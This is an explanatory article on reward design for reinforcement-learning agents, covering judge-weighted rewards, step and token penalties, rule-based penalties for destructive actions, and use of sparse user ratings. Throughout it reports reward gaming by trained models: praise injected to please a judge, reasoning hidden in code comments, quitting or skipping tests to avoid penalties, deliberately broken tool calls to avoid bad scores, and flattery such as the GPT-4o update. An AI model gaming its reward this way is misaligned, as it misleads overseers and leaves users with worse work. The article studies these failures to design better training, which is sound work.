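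### When the judge supplies most of the reward

For some work, a program can check only a small part of the result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines its rubric and its program checks at a ratio of nine to one. Only some of the training examples have a check, which gives either 0 or 25 points to match the top of the rubric's scale. If the ratio describes the weights, failing the check lowers the reward by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points. Gaining three points in total across the rubric's five criteria raises it by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so a slightly better score from the judge can outweigh a failed check.

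Such a mixture would be risky for an agent that has to complete tasks, but it is easier to justify for a world model. A good prediction of a terminal's output can still get timestamps and process IDs wrong, because nothing in the earlier conversation determines them. An exact check would therefore fail many useful predictions.

The judge's large share of the reward led to reward hacking. The model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The program checks helped counter this because praise can't affect them. The team also had the judge classify each part of the output and require an exact match wherever the correct content was predictable, so praise there earned nothing. They removed the model's reasoning before grading, so the judge received only the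 prediction.

Another option is to change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at every training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. It cites evidence that policies can learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their work declines. Giving the judge a smaller weight would reduce this problem but not remove it.

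## How can excess steps be penalised without teaching the agent to give up?

A step penalty avoids the biases of a judge, but an agent can reduce the penalty by giving up as well as by working efficiently. Which of these it learns depends on what the developer counts, which runs the penalty applies to, and how often the agent was succeeding when the developer introduced it.

### What to count

Developers usually penalise turns, tool calls, tokens or elapsed time. A turn is one response from the model, which may contain several tool calls. Whichever measure they choose, the agent can reduce it by using more of the others. A penalty per turn encourages long responses and several tool calls at once. A penalty per call encourages packing commands into one large script or skipping the last test. A penalty per token shortens the model's reasoning. A penalty on time encourages running tools in parallel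 but discourages running slow test suites.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a coding agent whose penalty covers most of these at once. The penalty is a weighted combination of six counts: the tokens in the agent's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Cursor doesn't publish the weights. It reports that such penalties led the model to efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel, but gives no figures. Parallel calls reduce the number of turns but not the number of calls, so the penalty on turns probably contributed most to this habit.

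Including many kinds of usage in the penalty also makes it harder for the agent to avoid it by shifting work to something uncounted. If thinking tokens were penalised and tool-call tokens were not, an agent could do its thinking in code comments. Cursor saw its model start to leave long chains of reasoning in comments, and gives this as an example of why it sometimes adds rewards for behaviour during training. It doesn't say what caused the habit.

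*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) penalises only the tokens that the model writes, so when an agent opens a huge file, the penalty covers the command but not the file's contents. FrogNano is a coding agent from Microsoft Research with 4 billion parameters. The team trained it in five rounds and introduced the penalty in the third, because the model's reasoning had grown longer and made training more expensive. The table shows average results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

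| Training round | Issues solved | Tokens written per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| 3 (penalty begins) | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

From the second round to the third, tokens fell by 19.4% while steps rose by about 12%. These rows don't isolate the penalty's effect, because every round used new training tasks and the fifth also allowed twice as many turns. The team also compared training with and without the penalty, and reports that the penalty limited token growth without noticeably harming performance.

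FrogNano also nearly stopped making parallel tool calls. The second round was the last in which they were common, and the finished agent's rate was 1.71%. A penalty on tokens gives the agent little reason to save turns, so it would do nothing to preserve the habit. Kim and colleagues partly restored it by training the model to imitate successful runs, with extra weight on runs from the second round. The rate of parallel calls rose to 17.7% and the average run shrank from 53.5 steps to 36.6, while the share of issues solved slipped from 61.5% to 59.6%. (The 53.5 comes from a different measurement than the 62.9 in the table.)

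Penalising extra turns doesn't guarantee parallel calls either. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows it. SMITH, which trains a model to write and use small tools, gives lower rewards to answers that take more turns, yet Tam and colleagues never saw the model make parallel calls during training. They suspect that the base model's habits and their reward design were both responsible.

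MiniMax (2026) uses elapsed time to train its M2 models, because a run that calls its tools in parallel can finish much faster than one that does the same work sequentially. Elapsed time reflects what users notice better than token counts do, but it also depends on how busy the machines are. Chambon and colleagues found that the speed of unchanged code varied widely on ordinary training machines. MiniMax divides a run's time by a reference time, which makes long and short tasks easier to compare but doesn't remove this noise.

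*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) penalises each response according to its length, with the maximum penalty for responses of more than 2,048 tokens. The last turn is exempt. An agent could avoid this penalty by spreading the same reasoning over more turns, so the penalty may shorten responses but lengthen runs. The method also penalises tool errors. Each penalty can reach 0.5, but their total is capped at 0.25 per turn, so a turn that is far too long and contains an error is penalised no more than a turn with only one of these faults.

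### When quitting pays

Suppose success earns 1, each further step costs c, and the agent needs k more steps to finish, with a probability p of succeeding. If it continues, it earns p − ck on average. If it stops now, it earns nothing more and pays nothing more. Continuing therefore pays only if

p > ck

With a penalty of 0.02 per step and 20 steps to go, the threshold probability of success is 0.4, so an agent with a one-in-three chance of success scores better on average by giving up. Steps already taken don't affect the comparison, because their penalty applies either way. The agent can learn to give up without calculating any of this, because training makes stopping more likely in situations where runs that stopped scored better than runs that continued.

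The threshold is lower if the agent can recognise a failed attempt early. If it finds out after 5 of the 20 steps whether its approach works, the penalty for a failure is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and continuing is better than giving up once p exceeds about 0.14.

Partial credit for unfinished work raises the chance of success an agent needs for continuing to be worthwhile. In the four-run example, run C failed after 5 steps but earned 0.45 from the judge for a polished report. Suppose an agent can collect that 0.45 by stopping now and would earn nothing from the judge if it continued. With 20 steps to go and a penalty of 0.02 per step, it needs a chance of success above 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85. A step penalty that is harmless with a success check alone can therefore encourage quitting once the developer adds a judge. A gate that awards the judge's score only on success removes this extra incentive.

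Giving up below the threshold is the right decision if c reflects the real burden of a step on the user or the developer. During training, though, p may be low only because the agent hasn't learned the task yet. An agent that succeeds 8% of the time would learn to stop before it could improve. To keep an agent trying when it has a 10% chance of success and 40 steps to go, the developer has to set c below 0.1 ÷ 40 = 0.0025. The developer can also introduce the penalty later in training, as Kim and colleagues did. FrogNano was already solving more than half of the benchmark's issues when they added theirs.

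A developer can also charge only successful runs. If the k remaining steps are the only ones that count towards the charge, continuing is worth

p × (1 − ck)

This is positive for any chance of success as long as ck is below 1. With the same 20 steps at 0.02 each, it is 0.6p, so even an agent with a 1% chance of success does better by continuing. If ck exceeds 1, which happens after 50 charged steps at 0.02 each, success earns less than failure, so a linear charge needs a floor or a cap.

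The drawback is that an agent that fails after 200 steps gets the same reward as one that fails after 5, so it has no incentive to stop and report that a task is impossible. A hard limit on turns at least caps the length of a failed run.

The table shows the difference for the four example runs, counting only success and the step penalty. As before, the penalty starts after 10 steps and reaches 0.3 at 30 steps. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

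| Run | Every run pays | Only successes pay |
|---|---|---|
| A: success in 30 steps | 0.70 (+0.67) | 0.70 (+0.63) |
| B: success in 10 steps | 1.00 (+1.25) | 1.00 (+1.31) |
| C: failure in 5 steps | 0 (−0.67) | 0 (−0.97) |
| D: failure in 30 steps | −0.30 (−1.25) | 0 (−0.97) |

When the step penalty applies to every run, training discourages the quick failure about half as strongly as the long one. If C and D were the only runs in the group, C would have an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce stopping after 5 steps.

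Lowering the penalty per step doesn't solve this under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction when failed runs differ only in that penalty. Cursor leaves out this division because it would greatly enlarge small differences in behaviour when all the runs in a group are equally correct. Without the division, the shortest failed run still scores highest, but only by the size of the penalty. Kim and colleagues do divide, but they discard groups in which every run succeeded or every run failed, so the penalty never determines an update alone. They lose little data because they choose tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

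### The shapes of four published penalties

The penalties from Cursor, MiniMax, FrogNano and SMITH differ in how the cost grows and in what happens to failed runs.

| System | How the cost grows | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Each extra unit costs less than the one before | No stated exemption |
| MiniMax-M2 | With time relative to a reference | Can earn the speed reward |
| FrogNano | By the same amount each time length doubles | Always 0 |
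| SMITH | Fastest between the second and third turns, flat from the fourth | Always 0 |

Cursor's penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + ax)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (a × (1 − q))

where x is the weighted combination of six counts, and a and q set the curvature. Cursor doesn't publish their values. With a = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). The penalty is then 2 at x = 3, 8 at x = 24 and 18 at x = 99. One more unit costs 0.47 at x = 3 but only 0.10 at x = 99. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones. Its reasoning is that users notice extra effort more on a task that needs only a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds.

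This shape also makes quitting less attractive as a run goes on. Suppose x is the number of steps and the penalty has a weight of 0.05. A task that needs 24 steps incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so the agent should start it only if its chance of success exceeds 0.4. If the agent has already taken 24 steps and needs 24 more, the extra penalty is 0.05 × (12 − 8) = 0.2, and the threshold falls to 0.2. The penalty could still discourage an agent from starting a hard task.

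MiniMax adds its speed reward to the reward for the task:

R = α × process reward + β × h(time taken ÷ reference time) + task reward

The process reward covers problems such as badly formed tool calls, and h is a function that falls as the run takes longer. MiniMax doesn't specify h, α or β. As written, the formula gives the speed reward whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose h is 1 minus the time ratio, β is 0.2, the reference time is 10 minutes and success earns 1. An agent that gives up after 1 minute earns 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that works for the full 10 minutes earns nothing for speed, so continuing has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success exceeds 0.18. MiniMax says the speed reward encourages solutions that are both correct and efficient, but doesn't report a separate measurement of its effect.

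FrogNano's reward for a successful run of n tokens is

R = 1 if n ≤ N

R = 1 − α × ln(n ÷ N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength. With α at 0.2, a success that uses twice the allowance earns 0.86, four times the allowance earns 0.72, and eight times earns 0.58. Each doubling costs about 0.14. The formula would reach zero only at about 148 times the allowance, so in practice success still beats failure.

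A run that solves the task but hits a limit on turns, tokens or time earns 0.5. This partial reward avoids treating correct work as a failure when the run is cut off, but still gives the agent a reason to finish in time. At α = 0.2, a run that finishes properly earns more than 0.5 unless it uses more than about 12 times the allowance.

SMITH multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on how many of its five turns the agent used. Under the published formula, correct answers after one to five turns get 0.88, 0.76, 0.448, 0.3 and 0.3 of the full reward, and wrong answers get nothing. Four and five turns earn the same, so the agent has no incentive to save the fifth turn. However, the paper's text puts the start of the 0.3 floor later than the formula does.

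Although SMITH never penalises failures for extra steps, its multiplier can discourage checking. Suppose the agent has an answer after two turns and could use a third to test it. The third turn cuts the multiplier from 0.76 to 0.448, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by a factor of more than about 1.7. An agent that is already 60% likely to be right gets a higher reward on average by answering at once, even if checking would guarantee a correct answer. Tam and colleagues chose the values from small preliminary runs and kept them fixed, and they don't report an experiment without the multiplier.

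FrogNano's milder penalty curve leaves the agent more room to check its work. At α = 0.2, increasing a run from 2 to 2.2 times the allowance lowers the reward for success from 0.861 to 0.842. A test that uses those extra steps is worth running if it raises the chance of success from 60% to about 61.4%. Penalising extra steps only in successful runs removes the incentive to quit, but a steep penalty can still make the agent submit work without testing it.

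### Penalising bad actions instead of all steps

A penalty on every step also discourages necessary tests, so developers can instead penalise only actions that a program recognises as bad. Li and Shi (2026) propose this in *RLVP* for agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a bank. Their rules cover actions that don't determine whether the task succeeds but matter to the people affected, such as calling outside business hours or repeating a request that someone has just refused.

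The agent still earns a reward for success, but a program also checks every action against the rules. The method penalises only the tokens of an action that breaks a rule, and gives credit for completing a required action, such as an identity check. It normalises the success reward and the rule-based signal separately before combining them.

Li and Shi tested the approach on TerminalBench, where agents do tasks by typing commands. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting files in bulk or dropping a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

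| Measure | Success reward only | Success reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and the agent didn't achieve this by becoming passive. The success rates differ by less than the variation between training runs, but both are so low that the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalties would reduce success in a capable agent. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit. On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, where agents often succeeded, the full method kept success high and removed nearly all violations.

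The paper gives four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. If the developer penalises "unproductive steps", the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to take no steps.
2. Keep the success reward as the main reason to act, and never train on penalties alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative, so that the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid.
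4. Make sure the agent can discover the correct behaviour and can't fake it.

The clearest evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model three times with each of five signals. When the signal was only a penalty for proof steps that produced errors, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. They call this the inaction trap. The three signals without penalties kept the agent working in every run, even the one that gave credit for any valid step. When the penalty was combined with credit for progress, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success.

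None of the five signals combined this error penalty with only a success reward. The experiment therefore shows that penalties alone fail, but the evidence that a success reward can prevent the collapse comes from other tasks. The rewards that worked there also included credits. In the full method, the researchers also showed the agent a few correct examples and phased out the rule-based signal once violations became rare. On the simulated tasks, versions without the credits and examples didn't reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

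An artificial file-editing task illustrates the first half of the fourth rule. To change a protected file, the agent had to read an access file and request access. If it skipped this, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access file, so a reward for reading it had no behaviour to reinforce, and every method that relied only on rewards ended with a success rate of zero. One demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the task perfectly.

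On a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced the program that judges whether an action was bad with a copy of the agent's own model. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were acceptable. Agents trained with the model as judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained with the program. None of the agents trained with the model as judge solved the tasks. Those trained with the program averaged 33% success, with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. One run with full success and two with none would produce these figures, so the evidence is stronger for violations than for success.

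The method also needs someone to write the rules, and Li and Shi tested it only on stand-ins for live phone calls.

### Penalising only useless steps

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, apply a similar idea directly to wasted effort. Their program flags six patterns:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that print fixed text
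- scripts that only print fixed text
- a turn without any action, unless it is the last one
- repeating a command within the same stage of work when nothing has changed in between

Each pattern is a concrete action or turn that a program can identify, consistent with Li and Shi's first rule. Wang and colleagues disagree with Li and Shi on credits, though. They give no reward for avoiding these patterns, so that the agent can't collect it by adding harmless steps. The agent's incentive to act comes from the success reward and from a separate score for completing each stage of the work, which depends partly on a judge.

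A successful run earns 1, and each step in a completed stage earns a further 0.5. A useless step in that stage gets −1 instead of 1.5, while the useful steps around it keep their full reward. Failed runs start at −1, and a useless step in one can score no higher than −1. Because the penalty applies to individual steps, a long run isn't penalised if all its steps are useful. Wang and colleagues use these step-level scores only when no run in the group succeeded or at least 75% did. In other groups, every step gets its run's success score.

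A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the penalties for 30 steps on software tasks solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified. After the same training without penalties, it solved 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the model trained with penalties repeated almost none.

This is good evidence that a penalty can both reduce steps and improve success, but the benefit partly depends on the rest of the reward. The judge's score had caused much of the waste, because without the penalties the agent learned to raise that score with unnecessary steps, such as running the same test repeatedly. A system that rewards only task success may have less of this behaviour to remove.

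Rules like these can also flag useful actions. An agent that starts a server may need to wait before testing it, and one that suspects a test is unreliable has good reason to run it twice. A developer would need exceptions for such cases, or the agent may learn to avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless change between two identical commands.

### When a penalty removes necessary work

Li and Shi found the inaction trap again in simulated airline customer service, where the agent has to follow company policy while changing bookings. They tried general rules that had worked on other tasks, such as confirming before any tool call that changes data. The agent learned to avoid violations by not making these risky calls at all, even though it needed them to serve the customer, and training collapsed within a few iterations.

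Rules taken from the airline's actual procedures didn't cause this collapse. The agent has to look up a reservation before it can change it correctly, so rewarding the lookup led towards success. Other rules prohibited changes that the policy never allows. But none of the rules beat training on success alone. Over 20 iterations, the average training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the success reward and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules about prohibited changes. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which the rules couldn't express.

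Li and Shi also tested an ordinary per-step penalty on a four-stage chain of file operations. The untrained model completed all four stages about 8% of the time. The penalty slowed training, as expected from the quitting threshold for an agent that usually fails. Li and Shi think such a penalty is useful only for very long tasks. Keeping the rule-based rewards on after the agent had learned to comply lengthened runs with unnecessary compliance and lowered final success.

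Efficiency pressure doesn't always reduce checking. Kim and colleagues compared FrogNano on the same issues before and after all five rounds, and found that the share of runs with a verification step rose from 53.4% to 94.3%. Within the third round, when the length penalty began, tool calls on the training tasks fell from 52.2 to 38.6 per run. General shell commands made up a smaller share of the calls, and reading and editing files made up a larger share, so the agent seems to have cut general shell activity first. Successful runs were also 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed runs of the same task to include a test after the final edit, so the success reward gave the agent a reason to keep testing.

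FrogNano still sometimes gave up too early, which accounted for about 7% of its failures. In the few runs that failed at step 80 or later, the agent had usually found the right files but submitted a patch it had described as incomplete, often after deciding that the task was too hard. Exempting failed runs from the step penalty avoids giving the agent a reason to quit, but it doesn't fully prevent quitting.

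More checking isn't enough to make an agent succeed. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software repairs that were far too hard for it, and rewarded it for running tests and making edits. Test runs rose to between 7.6 and 12.9 per episode in the two training runs, partly because the agent was rewarded for them directly, but it still solved nothing.

These experiments concern tool calls and tests, but penalties on steps or time can discourage questions to the user at least as easily. A question uses a whole turn, and if the user's reply time is counted, it can be the slowest step in the run. Asking helps only if the task is ambiguous and the success check depends on what the user meant. A developer who wants the agent to ask can exclude reply time from the measured time and necessary questions from the turn count.

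## How can occasional user ratings be used when most runs get none?

Users notice faults that tests, judges and step counts miss. But their ratings are rare, come from an unrepresentative minority and don't come with the group of runs that GRPO needs. Collecting more ratings solves only the first problem, because a larger sample of unrepresentative users is just as biased.

### Recovering the true satisfaction rate

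Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, satisfying 800 users and disappointing 200. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the disappointed users click thumbs-down, the developer sees 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. This suggests that 44% of users are satisfied, when the true figure is 80%.

A developer who knows the response rates can remove the bias by dividing each group's clicks by its response rate, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users respond, 8 clicks from the first group represent 800 satisfied users and 10 clicks from the second represent 200 dissatisfied ones, so the estimated satisfaction rate is 80%. The estimate is still noisy because it rests on only 18 clicks, and its standard error is about 8 percentage points.

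Usually the developer doesn't know the rates and can't work them out from the clicks. If q is the share of satisfied users, and r₊ and r₋ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, the clicks supply two equations for three unknowns:

1,000 × q × r₊ = 8

1,000 × (1 − q) × r₋ = 10

Each row of this table fits the same 18 clicks.

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
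|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 67% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* measures this bias using about 10,000 answers, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had graded as good. The researchers simulated users who rated only some answers, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond. The raw ratings implied that 26% of the answers were good. Dividing by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic still responded at different rates.

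Adding rough assumptions about those rates brought the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The assumptions, both with wide margins, were that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The test was favourable because 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew its basic response rates.

For a real product, the paper suggests estimating the second number by dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up, which assumes that half of all users are satisfied. In the example above, this gives 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, and correcting the clicks with that ratio just returns the assumed 50% satisfaction. The paper argues that the margins are wide enough to tolerate such errors. It also recommends checking the estimate against a small set of human-graded runs, which seems the safer basis if the developer picks those runs at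 random, including unrated ones.

Response rates can also change as the agent changes. Suppose training makes the agent more flattering and somewhat worse, so that it now satisfies 700 of 1,000 users. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer sees 14 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down. Dividing by the old rates of 1% and 5% gives 1,400 satisfied users and 180 dissatisfied ones. The corrected estimate of satisfaction therefore rises from 80% to 89%, even though actual satisfaction has fallen from 80% to 70%. The developer could still tell that the rates had changed, because the estimates add up to 1,580 users instead of 1,000.

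Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction can mislead. In the four-run example, run C failed its task, but its user was satisfied, at least until the failure was discovered.

### What it means to score silence as zero

The example reward counts a missing rating as 0, halfway between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. At the response rates above, the rating therefore averages +0.01 for a satisfied user and −0.05 for a dissatisfied one. With a weight of 0.2, satisfying a user who would otherwise have been disappointed raises the expected reward by 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012. If this takes one extra step beyond the tenth, the step lowers the reward by 0.015, so the agent loses reward on average unless the improvement also raises the task-check or judge score.

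The agent can gain about as much reward without making any user more satisfied as it can by turning a disappointed user into a satisfied one. If it talks a disappointed user out of complaining, it gains 0.010 on average. If it gets 10% of satisfied users to leave a positive rating instead of 1%, it gains 0.018 per satisfied user, which is more than it would gain by satisfying a disappointed one.

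The signal is also very noisy. If one way of working satisfies 80% of users and another 90%, their average ratings differ by 0.006, while individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The difference reaches two standard errors only after roughly 3,600 runs of each kind, about seven times as many as in a *DeepSeek-R1* training step.

Silence causes a different problem when a developer trains a model to predict clicks and labels every unclicked answer as bad. In the example, 792 of the 800 satisfied users would then count as dissatisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a click, such as copying an answer, as a sign that the user both liked the answer and was inclined to act on it, neither of which is observed directly. People copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy small talk, even when they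 enjoy it.

Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates both facts for every answer and uses the estimates to count an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked. The researchers tested it on three public datasets with known preferences, hiding most of the labels to imitate missing clicks. On one, UltraFeedback, a model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in true preferences, while ImplicitRM explained 52% and the best existing alternative 48%. The advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when clicks were rarest, but the lowest rate tested was one click for every ten liked answers, and hearts on Meta's chatbot are far rarer than that.

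The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of the hidden facts are already correct. The two estimates are also interchangeable in the training formula, so clicks alone can't distinguish an answer that many people like but few copy from one that few people like but nearly all of those copy. This is the same problem of unknown response rates, and solving it requires something other than clicks.

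### Four ways to use the ratings

Developers can add ratings directly to the reward, train a reward model to predict them, use signals from what users do next, or keep ratings out of the reward and use them to check its components.

| Use of ratings | Runs with a signal | How it copes with single runs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the reward | Rated runs only | Needs an algorithm that works without groups | Noise, and an agent that seeks clicks |
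| Reward model | All | Scores new attempts at old requests | An agent that exploits the predictor's mistakes |
| Later behaviour | Most runs where the user carries on | Depends on the method | Behaviour that has other causes |
| Checking other components | None | No comparison needed | Slow, and takes people's time |

Adding user ratings directly to the reward as a term is the simplest option, but it faces all three obstacles. Proximal Policy Optimization can train on single runs, but its baseline model then has to learn from the same rare ratings.

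### Reward models trained on ratings

A reward model trained on user ratings can score every run, even though few runs are rated. It can also score several new attempts at the same request, which provides the missing group for comparison. It doesn't remove bias, because it learns to predict how the users who left ratings would rate a run.

Han and colleagues at Meta used a million chatbot conversations to build a model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a heart. They raised the share of hearted answers in the training examples from 0.1% to 10% so that the model would have enough of them to learn from. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and a different weight for predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

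| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The predictor transferred to real users. But a 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100, and it doesn't measure how users who left no hearts felt. The chatbot became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users had often given hearts to farewells, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who were still talking.

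These weights differ from those in the four-run example because Han and colleagues gave each objective its own set of prompts and never added predicted hearts and helpfulness together for the same answer. An unhelpful goodbye therefore received no helpfulness penalty on the prompts scored for hearts. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high (a gate), but leave this for future work.

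A later project at Meta decided against training directly on such predictors. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. They trained predictors of hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, and found four faults:

- Users often skipped a clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the thumbs predictor preferred long answers to questions.
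- Thumbs-up clustered at the ends of conversations, where pleasantries are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied by type of conversation, so a predictor could score well by recognising the type.
- The predictors relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

The first of these matters most for agents, which often need to ask before acting. Nie and colleagues kept two predictors, one for whether the user would give a thumbs-up and one for whether the user would continue the conversation, and used them only to help rank candidate answers for supervised training. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' preferences.

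Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of that reward model's comparisons on user conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Annotators' choices can evidently be over-optimised too, although the team controls their quality much better than that of clicks.

To get groups for GRPO, the team takes a real conversation up to the user's last message, generates several new replies and scores them with the reward model. Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic gave 10.6% more depth of engagement than training on prompts from earlier versions. Requests to an agent are harder to replay because a new attempt could issue the same refund again, so the developer needs a safe copy of the customer's records or code as they stood at the time of the request.

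### Reading what users do next

Users' behaviour supplies far more data than their clicks on ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses this behaviour to train its coding agent. The company releases a version of the agent, observes how users respond, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its test suites and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. One cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from real sessions.

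Speed matters because the data should come from the version that is being trained. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues describe the objective as noisy and say that it needs large batches to make progress. They report these changes from live A/B tests, which give different users different versions:

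| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and an edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a click, because the user has to keep working with it. But Cursor doesn't publish the number of users, the margins of error or the weights, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Part of the reward comes from the agent's edits, so the edit measure is probably close to what the agent trained on. The agent also found two ways to avoid bad scores: making deliberately broken tool calls, and asking questions instead of attempting risky edits.

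Users currently react within about an hour of an edit. Cursor expects feedback on longer background tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result.

Users can also explain what went wrong in their next message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to extract two signals from that message. The first is a score of +1, 0 or −1 for the agent's previous turn, decided by majority vote over several readings. The second is a short hint, which the judge writes only if the message contains a usable correction. "You should have checked the file first" yields a score and a hint, while "thanks, looks good" yields only a score.

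To learn from a hint, the system adds it to the original request and measures how the model's probabilities for each word change. It then trains the model to move towards these new probabilities without the hint. This part doesn't need a group of runs, because it compares the same model with and without the hint.

The researchers tested the system with three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted the sessions needed before the agent's first reply met the user's preferences three times in a row, so a lower count is better.

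| Method | One model for all three users | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped, presumably because hints are informative but rare. But with one model per user, training was no faster than storing notes about the user. The preferences were also easy to detect: no bold text or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the assistant, and phrases such as "well done!" for the teacher. The test shows that the agent can quickly learn what users ask for, but it doesn't measure whether the homework, grading or comments improved.

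Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the judge as well. They show the model the user's follow-up message and calculate an advantage for each token of the original answer:

advantage of a token = ln(its probability with the follow-up ÷ its probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its advantage is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training discourages that word but can leave "YES" alone.

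They trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, without using any ratings. The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

Selection bias remains because about 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations had no follow-up message and so contributed nothing. A user who leaves in frustration looks the same as one who leaves satisfied. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever each user wants, so the model learns to agree with a user who wants agreement.

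### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user ratings is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

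The update combined the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI considered the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company believed that these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

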